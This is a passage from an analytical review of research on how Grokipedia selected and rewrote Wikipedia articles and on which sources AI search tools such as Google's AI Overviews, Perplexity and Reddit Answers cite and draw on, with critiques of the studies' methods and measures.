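The coarse popularity levels in Hadad and colleagues' model could produce the link with reverts on their own, even if xAI did not seek out pages on which editors were fighting. If xAI ranked pages by views, a page with 900 views a month had a much better chance of being chosen than a page with five, and it probably also had more reverts. The model treats the two pages as equally popular, so it would attribute part of the difference to the reverts. The large effect of views is convincing, partly because it agrees with Musk's account and with the 69 percent figure, but the smaller effect of disputes is much less certain.

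### Which of the included pages did Grok rewrite?

In the second regression, the number of references was the strongest predictor of whether Grokipedia rewrote a page's Wikipedia text. Grokipedia was more likely to rewrite pages with more references, edits or reverts. It was less likely to rewrite highly viewed pages than less viewed pages with similar references and editing.

The interaction between edits and reverts was positive but not statistically significant. Hadad and colleagues take this to mean that rewriting is associated with the presence of conflict rather than the intensity of editing. That doesn't really follow, because the number of edits had a significant positive effect of its own.

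According to the introduction to their paper, rewriting was more extensive for more prominent topics and less closely tied to references. In the regression, however, views lowered the probability of rewriting, and references were its best predictor. The abstract and conclusion match the regression.

The claim about prominence is easier to defend than the one about references. It could still be true of a simple comparison that holds nothing fixed. Suppose that among pages with few references, Grok rewrote 20 percent of the obscure ones and 10 percent of the popular ones, and that among pages with many references, it rewrote 70 percent of the obscure ones and 60 percent of the popular ones. Popular pages are then less likely to be rewritten in both groups. But if 80 percent of popular pages have many references and only 10 percent of obscure ones do, Grok rewrote 50 percent of all popular pages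 and 25 percent of all obscure ones. The simple comparison shows what happened to the pages people read most, while the regression estimates what popularity itself contributes.

The timing of the edit counts is also a problem. The edits and reverts come from the four weeks after Grokipedia's launch, although one passage of the paper refers to "the previous two months". Grok had already produced the articles by then, so these edits can't have influenced them and can only serve as a proxy for earlier disputes. That is reasonable for the page on climate change, where editors have argued for years, but less reasonable for the page on Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, which attracted a burst of editing because he died that month.

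Grokipedia may also have influenced Wikipedia. Bayer and Mitchsavl (2026), in *To wiki, perchance to groki*, a research review in The Signpost, describe a study by the Wake Forest University economists Tin Cheuk Leung and Koleman Strumpf. They studied 1.4 million Wikipedia pages about notable people, of which Grokipedia covered about 170,000 at launch. They paired covered pages with similar uncovered ones and compared how editing changed from before the launch to the three weeks after it. Editing rose more on the covered pages, and it rose most where Grokipedia's text differed most from Wikipedia's. Leung and Strumpf suggest that Grokipedia drew attention to these subjects or gave editors material they could use.

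Studying nearly the same weeks, one group uses editing to predict rewriting, while the other treats rewriting as a cause of editing. Leung and Strumpf's design is better suited to questions of cause because it measures change relative to the period before the launch, but it doesn't rule out that the most heavily rewritten biographies, many of them of politicians, were simply in the news more that November.

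### What the Wikipedia notice shows

Hadad and colleagues decided whether Grok had rewritten a page by checking for a licence notice, not by comparing the texts. Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt its articles if they credit the source and release the result on the same terms, so many Grokipedia pages end with a notice that their content "is adapted from Wikipedia". The researchers counted every page with this notice as unchanged and every page without it as rewritten, even though "adapted" allows for changes.

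Triedman and Mantzarlis searched for the same notice and found it on 496,058 pages, or 56 percent. To compare the texts, they cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words) and used a Google model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then matched each Wikipedia passage with the most similar passage in the corresponding Grokipedia article and averaged the similarity scores. Identical articles would score 1.

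The average similarity score was 0.90 for pages with the notice and 0.77 for pages without it. The scores measure how alike two articles are, not what percentage of the text was copied. Two people who wrote independently about the same power station would also get a fairly high score, because their articles would cover much the same things. Similarity was highest in the introduction and fell steadily further down the page.

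The pages without the notice were also much longer. Measured by its outline of headings, the median one was about 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart. The notice clearly separates two kinds of article. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI gave Grok different instructions for each, but *LLMpedia (2026)*, a paper about an encyclopedia generated from a language model's own knowledge, notes that xAI has not disclosed how it makes Grokipedia.

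The notice doesn't cleanly separate copied pages from rewritten ones, though. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no notice, but its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Hadad and colleagues' method would count this page as rewritten. The pages with the notice had a public log of the changes Grok had made to the Wikipedia text. The method would count the page on the Canadian actress Ellen David as unchanged, even though Grok had replaced a long sentence listing her films with a more readable summary and a table.

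Bayer and Mitchsavl similarly object that if pages with the notice were exact copies, their average similarity should be 1.0, not 0.90. This is a fair point, but edits by Grok don't explain the whole gap. Grokipedia may have copied an older version of an article, and stripping the formatting from two different websites rarely leaves exactly the same text.

Similarity scores can also miss important changes, because one added sentence would hardly affect the average for a whole article. Tuquero found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added a line saying that her father died in May 2021. It cited a 2017 list of Canadian indie songs, published while he was still alive.

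### How the notice could distort the result

Random mistakes would mostly make the effects in the regression look smaller than they are. Mistakes that are more common on some kinds of page than others are worse, because they can reverse a result. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 obscure and 1,000 popular pages.

| | Obscure pages | Popular pages |
|---|---|---|
| New text, no notice | 300 | 300 |
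| Copied text, no notice | 100 | 0 |
| Copied and then edited, with notice | 50 | 200 |
| Copied unchanged, with notice | 550 | 500 |
| **Counted as rewritten** | **400** | **300** |
| **Actually changed** | **350** | **500** |

Grok changed more of the popular pages here, but anyone relying on the notice would conclude that it had rewritten more of the obscure ones. Something like this could explain the finding that views lower the probability of rewriting. Grok could plausibly make more small corrections to well-known pages, or notices could be missing more often from pages that nobody checks, but it is unknown whether either happened. Triedman and Mantzarlis were unable to collect the edit logs, which would help to settle the question.

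The apparent effect of views may also result from selection, because the second regression includes only pages that made it onto Grokipedia, and pages with few views rarely did. Those that did may have been unusual in some way that also made a rewrite more likely, such as covering a subject that interested xAI. Low views would then go with rewriting even if popularity had no influence on rewriting.

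The findings on disputes and references have better support, because Triedman and Mantzarlis found similar patterns in the texts themselves. They looked at 2,056 Grokipedia articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial. The average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles, and 93.1 percent had no notice. The paper compares this with 56 percent, which is the share of all pages that have the notice. About 44 percent of all pages lack it, so the contrast is larger than the paper suggests. Most subjects on such a list have been controversial for a long time, so the editing that followed Grokipedia's launch is unlikely to explain the difference.

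Consistent with this, Mohammadi and Yasseri found that most heavily edited pages differed clearly from Wikipedia. Their score combined several measures of similarity, as the news site PsyPost explains, and didn't use the notice. However, they had no comparable sample of rarely edited pages.

The evidence about references is less direct. Triedman and Mantzarlis took a random sample of 30,000 articles and used a Wikimedia model to predict the quality grade of each Wikipedia version. Articles in the two highest grades were far more likely to lack the notice on Grokipedia, and they resembled their Wikipedia versions less. Short and basic articles more often carried the notice. The best Wikipedia articles usually have many references, so this agrees with the regression.

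A page's subject may explain part of the pattern. In the same sample, articles on biography, politics, history, war, business and religion mostly lacked the notice, while those on biology, computing, engineering and sport mostly had it. Hadad and colleagues' regression does not include subject as a variable. If articles on politics and history have more references than articles on biology and sport, and xAI wanted new text on politics and history, the number of references would predict rewriting even if it played no part in the decision.

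Text similarity would be a better outcome measure than the notice. Triedman and Mantzarlis published their copy of Grokipedia and the embeddings of its passages, so anyone could rerun the regression with that measure and add subject as a factor. The effects of disputes and references would probably remain in some form, but the effect of page views might not.

The split between copied and new text also matters for accuracy audits. An auditor who picked 100 Grokipedia articles at random in November 2025 would have got about 56 with the notice and spent much of the time checking sentences written by Wikipedia's volunteers. The auditor would learn rather little about Grok as a writer from a good average score, which could also hide problems in the other 44 articles. Tuquero found problems mostly in the passages that differed from Wikipedia, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found much weaker sourcing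 in the articles without the notice. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the two groups separately, or better still by separating copied sentences from new ones.

### After the growth to six million articles

The inclusion result describes Grokipedia in its first week, and the site soon grew. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) note in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* that it had over a million articles in November 2025. By August 2026, DiResta and Robertson found 5.9 million pages in its site map, the list of addresses a website publishes for search engines.

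If nearly all of Grokipedia's articles matched a Wikipedia page, it would cover more than 80 percent of the English Wikipedia. The 0.005 probability that it includes a page with few views would then be badly out of date, since most Wikipedia pages get few views. The real share could be lower, because some of the new articles may have no counterpart on Wikipedia and a few may be duplicates. But too few popular pages were left to account for five million new articles.

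In hindsight, the first regression probably measured the order in which xAI worked through Wikipedia rather than a lasting judgment about what belongs in an encyclopedia. Hadad and colleagues describe inclusion as the first point where a generative system shapes knowledge, but for Grokipedia this was true for a few months at most. An auditor can't tell from a single snapshot whether a missing page is still in the queue or whether someone decided to leave it out, and would have to copy the site several times to see which gaps remain.

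The growth has made less difference to readers than to the article count. The launch articles already covered the subjects that drew 69 percent of Wikipedia's views. If readers of the two sites have similar interests, the five million articles added since can account for at most 31 percent of Grokipedia's views. DiResta and Robertson found that popular Grokipedia articles had millions of views, while millions of minor ones had none.

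The findings on rewriting are also dated. Vlahos and colleagues compared versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government in various countries, and found that the average length fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500. Grok must have rewritten or cut much of the text that Triedman and Mantzarlis, and Hadad and colleagues, had measured, possibly in the mass rewrite of March 2026. Shorter articles leave more out, so for a reader in late 2026, the choice of facts and sources within an article probably matters more than the choice of which subjects have one.

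## What do AI search tools take from the sources they use?

Most AI search tools list their sources, so researchers can count how often the tools cite each website, download the cited pages and check how much of an answer each page supports. The tools have no fixed articles that researchers can compare with Wikipedia's.

These lists are imperfect records, since a tool may read pages it doesn't cite. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a paper on how websites get into AI answers, describes a study by Strauss and colleagues of roughly 14,000 chatbot conversations with web search. They found a substantial gap between the pages the models appeared to visit and the pages they cited. A tool may also cite pages it barely uses, which is why *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) distinguishes nominal citations from deeper ones.

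*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Overview from December 2025 that declared Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the fight. The Overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim. Someone who counted citations would have recorded the post as one source among several, although the answer came entirely from it.

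### Which websites do the tools cite?

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares five systems on the same 11,000 questions. The questions are real Google searches from around 2018, with 1,000 on each of 11 topics such as music, religion and sport. The systems were ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, and Perplexity's search service combined with a version of xAI's Grok 4.1. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what ChatGPT does now.

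With web search, GPT-4o-mini typically cited three pages. AI Overviews appeared for 58 percent of the questions and cited seven pages on average. Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system. It appeared in the ordinary Google results for 81 percent of the questions. Perplexity cited it for 58 percent, GPT-4o-mini for 49 percent and AI Overviews for 28 percent. The figure for AI Overviews seems to include the questions for which no Overview appeared. If so, about half of the Overviews that appeared cited Wikipedia.

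The systems differed most in their use of social media and forums. These made up 13.4 percent of the sites in ordinary Google results and 8.5 percent of those in AI Overviews, but only 0.1 percent of those GPT-4o-mini cited and practically none of Perplexity's. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3 percent of the sites GPT-4o-mini cited, compared with 10.3 percent for AI Overviews. Sources also varied by subject; for questions about religion, AI Overviews cited the question-and-answer site Quora 21 percent of the time.

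Huang and colleagues compared the 100 sites that each system cited most, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. GPT-4o-mini and ordinary Google search scored 25 percent, which means they shared 40 of their top 100 sites. AI Overviews and ordinary Google search scored 68 percent, or about 81 shared sites.

These lists pool thousands of questions, so two tools could both cite Wikipedia often but for different questions. Grossman and colleagues compared the exact pages that three Google products returned for the same question and found much less agreement. Their 11,500 queries included real searches, shopping queries and debate questions. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each product returned about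 nine pages, so an Overview and the ordinary results shared roughly three.

Randomness explains only part of this disagreement. Two runs of the same query, on the same kind of device and in the same place, produced sets of AI Overview sources with a similarity of 0.66 and sets of ordinary results with a similarity of 0.78. Ordinary search engines also disagree with each other. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, the ordinary results of Google and Bing were even less alike than Google's ordinary results and its AI products.

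In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used software to send Google a larger set of searches, 55,393 trending ones, between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They got 7,583 Overviews, a rate of 13.7 percent. Overviews appeared for 64.7 percent of searches phrased as questions but 9.5 percent of the others. They appeared for 7.5 percent of trending searches about politics, yet when Grossman and colleagues asked what individual members of Congress and their election opponents were known for, they got an Overview 93.8 percent of the time. Any estimate of how often people see an Overview therefore depends heavily on which searches are tested.

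On average, 70.2 percent of the websites that an Overview cited also appeared on the first page of ordinary results. Xu and colleagues counted whole websites instead of exact pages, so this figure can't be compared directly with the much lower agreement that Grossman and colleagues found. The first pages in their study also held about 32 links each, half of them to social media and similar platforms. Only 48 percent of the cited websites were among the top ten results.

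Xu and colleagues also scored the websites' credibility on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. The news agency Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, and those on the first page averaged 0.611. The difference comes from the lower results on the page. The top ordinary result scored 0.777 in a comparison where the Overviews averaged 0.740, and the top five results were about level with the Overviews. Someone who reads only the first two or three links would have seen slightly more credible sites without the Overview. The ratings cover only 60 percent of the Overview links and 49 percent of the others.

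The researchers then ran an accuracy audit, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge, that compared the 98,020 claims in the Overviews with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 percent, conflicted with each other on 1.4 percent and didn't mention 7.0 percent. The 11 percent without clear support is probably an overestimate, partly because the researchers didn't download social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also changed between the time of the Overview and the download.

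Xu and colleagues label the 7.0 percent "omitted", meaning that these claims appear in the Overview but not in the sources. The audit did not look for facts in the sources that are missing from the Overview.

### How to measure what each source contributes

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces two measures of whether a summary of many documents, such as product reviews or news articles, fairly represents the different opinions in them. An older approach required the mix of opinions in the summary to match the mix in the documents, which works badly when documents repeat each other.

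Suppose a hotel has six positive reviews, which all praise the view, and three negative ones, which complain about the noise, the lift and the breakfast respectively. A summary with one sentence about the view and one about each complaint seems reasonable, but three of its four sentences are negative while two-thirds of the reviews are positive. To match the proportions in the reviews, the summary would have to praise the view six times or drop most of the complaints.

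Li and colleagues instead measure how much of the summary each review supports. All six positive reviews support the sentence about the view, and each negative review supports the sentence about its own complaint. Every review supports one sentence in four, so the summary counts as perfectly even. In a small test with Amazon reviews where the old and new measures disagreed, human judgments matched the new one more often.

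Huang and colleagues adapted the method to AI search, treating every cited page as a separate group. They applied it to 1,100 questions per system, in these steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits an answer into single factual statements, about 16 on average. Software merges statements that mean the same thing.
2. Other software downloads the cited pages and cuts each one into overlapping passages of about 100 words.
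3. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, estimates the probability that a passage implies a statement. It does this for every pair of passage and statement.
4. For each page and statement, the researchers keep the highest probability among the page's passages.
5. They average these probabilities over the statements that the sources cover. The result is the page's coverage, *p*, a number between 0 and 1.

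Equal Coverage is the average distance between each page's coverage and the mean. For an answer with *n* sources:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Equal Coverage = (|p₁ − mean| + |p₂ − mean| + … + |pₙ − mean|) ÷ n

Suppose an answer cites an encyclopedia, a newspaper and a forum, with coverages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the distances from the mean are 0.3, 0 and 0.3. Their average, 0.2, is the answer's Equal Coverage. Despite the name, a higher score means that the answer uses its sources less equally, and zero means that it uses them all to the same degree.

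Equal Coverage can't show whether a tool neglects the same kind of source every time. If a second answer had coverages of 0.2 for the encyclopedia, 0.5 for the newspaper and 0.8 for the forum, its Equal Coverage would also be 0.2, although the encyclopedia and the forum have swapped places. Coverage Parity detects these patterns across many answers:

gap for a kind of source = average of (p − mean) over all sources of that kind

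Coverage Parity = average of these gaps, ignoring plus and minus signs

In the two answers above, the encyclopedia is 0.3 above the mean in one and 0.3 below it in the other, so its gap is zero. The forum's gap is also zero, and so is Coverage Parity. If both answers had favoured the encyclopedia, the gaps would have been +0.3, 0 and −0.3, and Coverage Parity would have been 0.2. The separate gaps are usually more informative than the combined score because they show which kind of source gained or lost.

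Huang and colleagues describe coverage as the fraction of a source's content that the summary captures, but their formula measures the share of the summary's statements that a source supports. Like an ordinary accuracy score, it doesn't detect what the summary leaves out. To measure omissions, they would have to split the sources into statements too and look for each one in the summary.

The measure also can't show where a statement came from. If Wikipedia and a forum post both give the year a bridge opened, both get credit for it, whichever one the model used. The model might also have used neither and produced the year from its training data.

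### Which sources count for more?

The average cited page had a coverage of 0.500 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, 0.447 in AI Overviews and 0.332 in Perplexity's answers. Huang and colleagues interpret the difference between GPT-4o-mini and AI Overviews as a trade-off, in which Overviews cite more sources but use each one less thoroughly. But the difference could arise simply because Overviews divide their statements among more pages. If every statement in an answer came from exactly one page, average coverage would be 0.5 with two pages and 0.2 with five. GPT-4o-mini's answers in this part of the study cited 2.7 pages on average, and the Overviews cited 5.0. Adding a specialist page to support one extra detail would lower a tool's average coverage.

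Equal Coverage was 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.177 for AI Overviews and 0.178 for Perplexity. The difference between GPT-4o-mini and AI Overviews was statistically significant, but Overviews had appeared for only some of the questions. When the researchers compared the two systems on the 338 questions for which both had a usable score, the averages were 0.159 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.166 for AI Overviews, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is no good evidence that either system uses its sources more evenly than the other. Average coverage still differed, at 0.500 and 0.440, but matching the questions doesn't remove the effect of citing more pages.

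The table shows, in percentage points, how far each kind of source was above or below the average source in the same answer.

| Kind of source | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Government sites | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Social media and forums | too few | −22.1 | too few |
| Pages with a negative tone | −3.7 (may be chance) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
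| Pages under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
| Pages over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

Wikipedia was the most cited site, and it supported more of the answer than the other sources cited with it. In AI Overviews, coverage for forums was 22.1 points below the average of about 45 percent, so a typical forum page supported roughly half as much of the answer as other sources. A reader who sees Reddit in the list of links might reasonably assume that it contributed more.

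However, part of the pattern comes from step 4 of the method, in which the researchers keep only a page's best passage. A long page has more chances to match. If every passage had a 10 percent chance of seeming to support a given statement by accident, a page with two passages would have a 19 percent chance of at least one match, and a page with 20 would have an 88 percent chance.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of questions by averaging over all of a page's passages instead. The disadvantage of short pages went from −14.8 points to +1.8 for GPT-4o-mini, from −21.7 to −1.1 for AI Overviews and from −14.5 to +0.7 for Perplexity. Averaging isn't clearly better, because it penalises a long page that has one perfect passage and many irrelevant ones. But the preference for long sources nearly disappears under this other sensible method, so it's hard to be confident in it.

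The same problem probably affects some of the other results. Wikipedia articles are often long and forum posts are often short, so length could account for some of the difference between them. Khan Academy was the worst-covered site in AI Overviews, at 31.1 points below average, but it has many videos and exercises, so its low score may just mean that the software found little text to download. Comparing Wikipedia and forum pages of similar length would show how much of the difference remains.

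The result for negative pages is also hard to interpret. Software classified the tone of each page, and a page can have a negative tone because it criticises someone, describes a disease or is an angry forum post. These kinds of page may well deserve different treatment. The study also didn't measure political slant.

Huang and colleagues say that people who ask different tools the same question get different "answer bubbles", or system-specific versions of reality. They show that the tools cite different sites and write in different styles. But they did not compare what the tools' answers to each question claimed. Most of the questions ask for facts, so two tools could cite entirely different pages and still give the same answer, such as the date of the first mobile phone call.

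### What happens when someone asks Reddit Answers the same question again?

Questions about personal problems often have no single factual answer, so the choice of sources matters more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, which summarises Reddit discussions. Goyal and Chandrasekharan also worked on *Answer Bubbles*, and the two audits use some of the same software.

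The researchers took posts from 20 Reddit communities where people ask for advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. Ten of the communities were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were smaller, with a median of 210,000. Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the full posts, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano to condense them into 10,000 short questions. They put each question to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart, and collected 30,000 answers and their source threads, which contained 14.68 million comments.

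Two runs used exactly the same posts 41.8 percent of the time for questions from the large communities and 24.6 percent of the time for questions from the small ones. When the two sets of posts differed, they often overlapped little. The median Jaccard similarity for such pairs in the large communities was 0.26.

Retrieval, the step in which the tool searches for posts, caused nearly all of the variation. For large communities, when two runs on the same question retrieved identical posts, the texts were almost identical in 89.6 percent of cases. When the posts differed, the texts were almost identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. For small communities, the texts were almost identical in 74.8 percent of cases when the posts matched and in 0.01 percent when they differed.

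Still, different posts often led to similar answers. Across all pairs from the large communities, the median similarity in meaning was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is identical. Two different questions from the same community scored about 0.33. A person who asks twice may therefore read much the same advice from different people, although this score could miss an important warning that appeared in only one answer.

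Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, also found that retrieval largely determines what an AI search tool uses. Every day for 90 days in the summer of 2026, they collected answers to commercial questions, mostly about American internet providers, from newer models than Huang and colleagues used. When they replayed the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, it cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Retrieval accounted for 32 percent of the variation in how often it cited different pages of the same website, while length, headings, closeness to the questions and other properties of the pages accounted for only 2.8 percent. This strong relationship isn't surprising, because the tool cited only pages it had retrieved. But that limit also means that better writing by the model can't restore a source the search missed.

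The citations also changed over time. In any two-week period, about two-thirds of the variation between pages of the same website was repeatable. Ten weeks later, the share that still held was 14 percent for OpenAI's model, 29 percent for Gemini and zero for Perplexity. Anyone who audits these tools with a single run can easily mistake a temporary pattern for a lasting one. The sources in AI Overviews also became noticeably less consistent when Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", than when they repeated it exactly.

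### Whose comments reach the answer?

A typical Reddit Answers response drew on posts from about seven communities. When a question came from a large community, only 17.7 percent of the posts came from that same community. For questions from small communities, the share was 15.7 percent, and roughly two-thirds of the posts came from larger communities.

Goyal and colleagues treat this as an editorial choice about which parts of Reddit to draw answers from, but their method may have caused some of it. They used GPT-5.4 nano to remove details such as nationality from the questions unless they were essential. One question from a New Zealand personal finance community became "What are the best options for kids savings accounts?" The question no longer indicated that the person lived in New Zealand, so Reddit Answers had little basis for searching communities there.

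The researchers also found that the tool retrieved the post a question came from for 35.7 percent of questions from large communities and 42.6 percent from small ones. It did so more often when the post had a high score (upvotes minus downvotes). For 79.3 percent of a sample of 589 questions, no retrieved post was closer in meaning to the question than the original post. This is weaker evidence of poor retrieval than it seems, because GPT-5.4 nano wrote each question from the original post, so almost no other post could be as close. The original post is also a request for help, and a thread with slightly different wording might contain better advice.

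The most useful part of the audit compares comments within the same thread. These comments share a subject, so its popularity or unusualness can't explain why the tool chose one over another. Goyal and colleagues recorded whether Reddit Answers listed or quoted each comment, and used a form of logistic regression to estimate how different features changed the odds that it would.

A comment's score mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in its rank by score within the thread multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88. A typical selected comment had a higher score than 91 percent of the comments in its thread, while a typical unselected one was near the middle. About 92 percent of selected comments replied directly to the original post, compared with 53 percent of all comments. Selected comments also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours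 for the rest. Longer comments and those with links were also more likely to be selected.

The tool rarely chose disputed or unpopular comments. Only 0.53 percent of the selected comments had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1 percent of all comments. Selected comments were also about one-sixth as likely to have Reddit's "controversial" mark, which goes to comments with many upvotes and many downvotes. In a regression that accounts for score and other features, the mark lowered the odds of selection by only about a quarter, so most of the difference comes from the tool's general preference for highly voted comments. Either way, a reader is unlikely to see a minority view.

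Style also mattered. An increase of one standard deviation in formality raised the odds by 49 percent, and words such as "should" and "must" raised them slightly. The same increase in descriptions of personal experience lowered the odds by 21 percent. Reddit's voters also tend to prefer formal comments over personal ones, which explains part of these results. When the researchers compared comments with similar scores, positions and ages, the effect of formality fell to 21 percent and that of personal experience to 14 percent.

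Reddit Answers rewrote the comments it selected in a more impersonal voice. Across 1,000 questions, first-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06 percent of the words in the answers. The share of words about the past also fell, from 2.7 to 0.9 percent. Goyal and colleagues argue that this turns testimony into general advice, so readers can't tell what kind of evidence they are getting.

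Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a summary can't include "I had this operation" except as a quotation. It could read "one user had this operation and needed six weeks to recover" or "recovery takes six weeks". Only the second version hides that the evidence is one person's experience, but the count of first-person words treats both alike. Reddit Answers also displays quotations from the comments, which the figure of 0.06 percent presumably excludes, so readers still see some of the commenters' own words. Counting how many personal claims kept their attribution would test the argument better.

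Goyal and colleagues used two automatic judges to check whether the comments supported the answers, but the results differed widely. In a sample of 2,000 claims, MiniCheck, a model made for this task, classified 28.8 percent as unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini classified 11.0 percent that way. Both classified the same 8.7 percent as unsupported. Advice that combines several people's comments is probably harder to check than the mostly factual claims in AI Overviews. For those claims, the judge that Xu and colleagues used matched human annotators on 98 of a sample of 100.

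### Do the tools remove hedging?

Huang and colleagues report that web search reduces hedging by up to 60 percent. They compared answers written with web search to answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without it, not to the sources. Words that express uncertainty, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", made up 2.5 percent of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5 percent in its answers with search, 1.0 percent in AI Overviews and 2.2 percent in Perplexity's answers.

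Less hedging may well be an improvement. A model should hedge if it is unsure of a film's release date, but it doesn't need to once it has found the date on a reliable page. The 40 percent fall within GPT-4o-mini is a fairer measure of the effect of search than the 60 percent figure, which compares GPT-4o-mini with AI Overviews. AI Overviews use a Gemini model, are shorter and appear for only some of the questions.

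The paper also states that search preserved confident language, but words such as "always" and "never" became less common too, falling from 1.0 percent to 0.7 percent in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search and to 0.5 percent in AI Overviews. Uncertain words fell more, so the ratio of confident to uncertain words rose from 0.39 to 0.49, making the answers somewhat more assertive on balance.

Goyal and colleagues compared Reddit Answers' text with the comments it quoted and found more hedging in the answers. Words that express uncertainty made up 4.0 percent of the quoted comments and 4.7 percent of the answers, a rise of 17 percent, while words that express certainty fell by 14 percent. Reddit Answers doesn't seem to have filtered out hedged comments, because they were about as likely to be chosen as others when the researchers compared only direct replies to the post.

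The researchers also gave the same 1,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search. GPT-4o-mini's answers contained 21 percent fewer words expressing uncertainty than the Reddit comments, while GPT-5's contained about as many. Only seven of the models' 4,170 citations were to Reddit, so neither result shows what the models did to their sources.

The two audits therefore don't contradict each other. Huang and colleagues show that a model hedges less when it can search, while Goyal and colleagues show that one tool hedges slightly more than the people it summarises. Neither supports a general claim that AI search leaves out its sources' hedges, although Xia and colleagues did find hedges missing from some browser summaries. Counting hedging words is also a crude measure, since an answer could drop an important "may" from a claim about a medicine and add a harmless "perhaps" elsewhere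 without changing the count.

### Do relevance and quality explain the uneven use of sources?

A tool that used all its sources equally would often write worse answers. If someone asks when a war ended and the search returns an encyclopedia article, a government archive and a joke on a forum, the answer should take very little from the joke. Low coverage of forums could therefore mean that the tool is working properly. This is a serious objection to treating Equal Coverage or Coverage Parity as measures of fairness.

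Huang and colleagues call their measures descriptive and say they can't determine whether a neglected source was irrelevant, repetitive or poor. Matching the questions makes the comparison between tools fairer, and averaging over passages tests the effect of length, but neither of these main checks controls for how relevant a page is. Most of the questions are factual, so an encyclopedia will often be the best source.

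Xu and colleagues measured quality more directly, and their results partly support the objection. The websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those on the full first page of results, partly because the Overviews cited social media and similar platforms much less (14.2 percent compared with 49.9 percent). The cited websites that did not appear on the first page were slightly more credible than those that did. But the scores rate whole websites, and a credible website can have an irrelevant page. The Overviews' sources also scored higher on two alternative credibility ratings, but a third, based on links between news sites, showed no clear difference.

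Relevance affects which pages the tools cite. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, so the website's reputation could not explain the differences. They compared a question for which a tool had cited a page with one for which it hadn't cited that page. The page matched the first question more closely in 88 percent of comparisons. Boxes of frequently asked questions, which marketing advisers often recommend, seemed to help when the researchers compared different websites, but only because well-known websites used them more often. The boxes did not seem to help when the researchers compared pages of the same website.

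In controlled experiments, the same researchers also gave the models products with identical facts and changed only the brand names. The models ranked the products differently, which relevance and quality can't explain. A familiar name or an early position among the sources can therefore be enough to change what a model selects. These experiments concern shopping, so they don't show that a model favours Wikipedia over an equally good page about history.

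Goyal and colleagues made the most thorough attempt in an observational study to rule out relevance as the explanation. Comments that answer the question directly might do well for that reason, and might also tend to be formal and get more votes. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the original post. The effect of the score hardly changed, with the odds multiplied by 2.86 instead of 2.88. The effect of formality fell from 49 to 33 percent, and that of personal experience from 21 to 13 percent. Several smaller results disappeared, including those for hedging and certainty.

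They also used Oster's test, a method from economics, to estimate how strong an unmeasured factor such as relevance would have to be to explain the remaining results. It would need to be about 2.7 times as strongly related to selection as the measured controls to remove the effect of formality, and about six times as strongly related to remove that of personal experience. These figures are reassuring, but the measured factors explained only 13 percent of the variation in which comments the tool chose, and the test relies on the assumption that adding all the unmeasured ones would raise this to about 17 percent. If relevance matters much more than that, it could explain more of the results than these figures indicate.

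Votes partly measure quality, and many people would want a summary of Reddit to favour comments that other users found helpful. But early comments have more time to collect votes, and experiments on other websites have shown that an item's existing votes influence how later users rate it. A high score therefore reflects a mixture of merit, timing and luck, and Reddit Answers amplifies the effects of all three when it favours highly voted comments.

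A more direct test would be to ask people to rate how relevant and reliable each page or comment is before they see the AI's answer. Researchers could then compare sources with similar ratings and check whether Wikipedia still contributed more than a forum, or a formal comment more than a personal one. The Reddit data would suit this well, because each thread contains both the comments the tool used and those it left out.

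## What happens to disagreement when sources are merged into one text?

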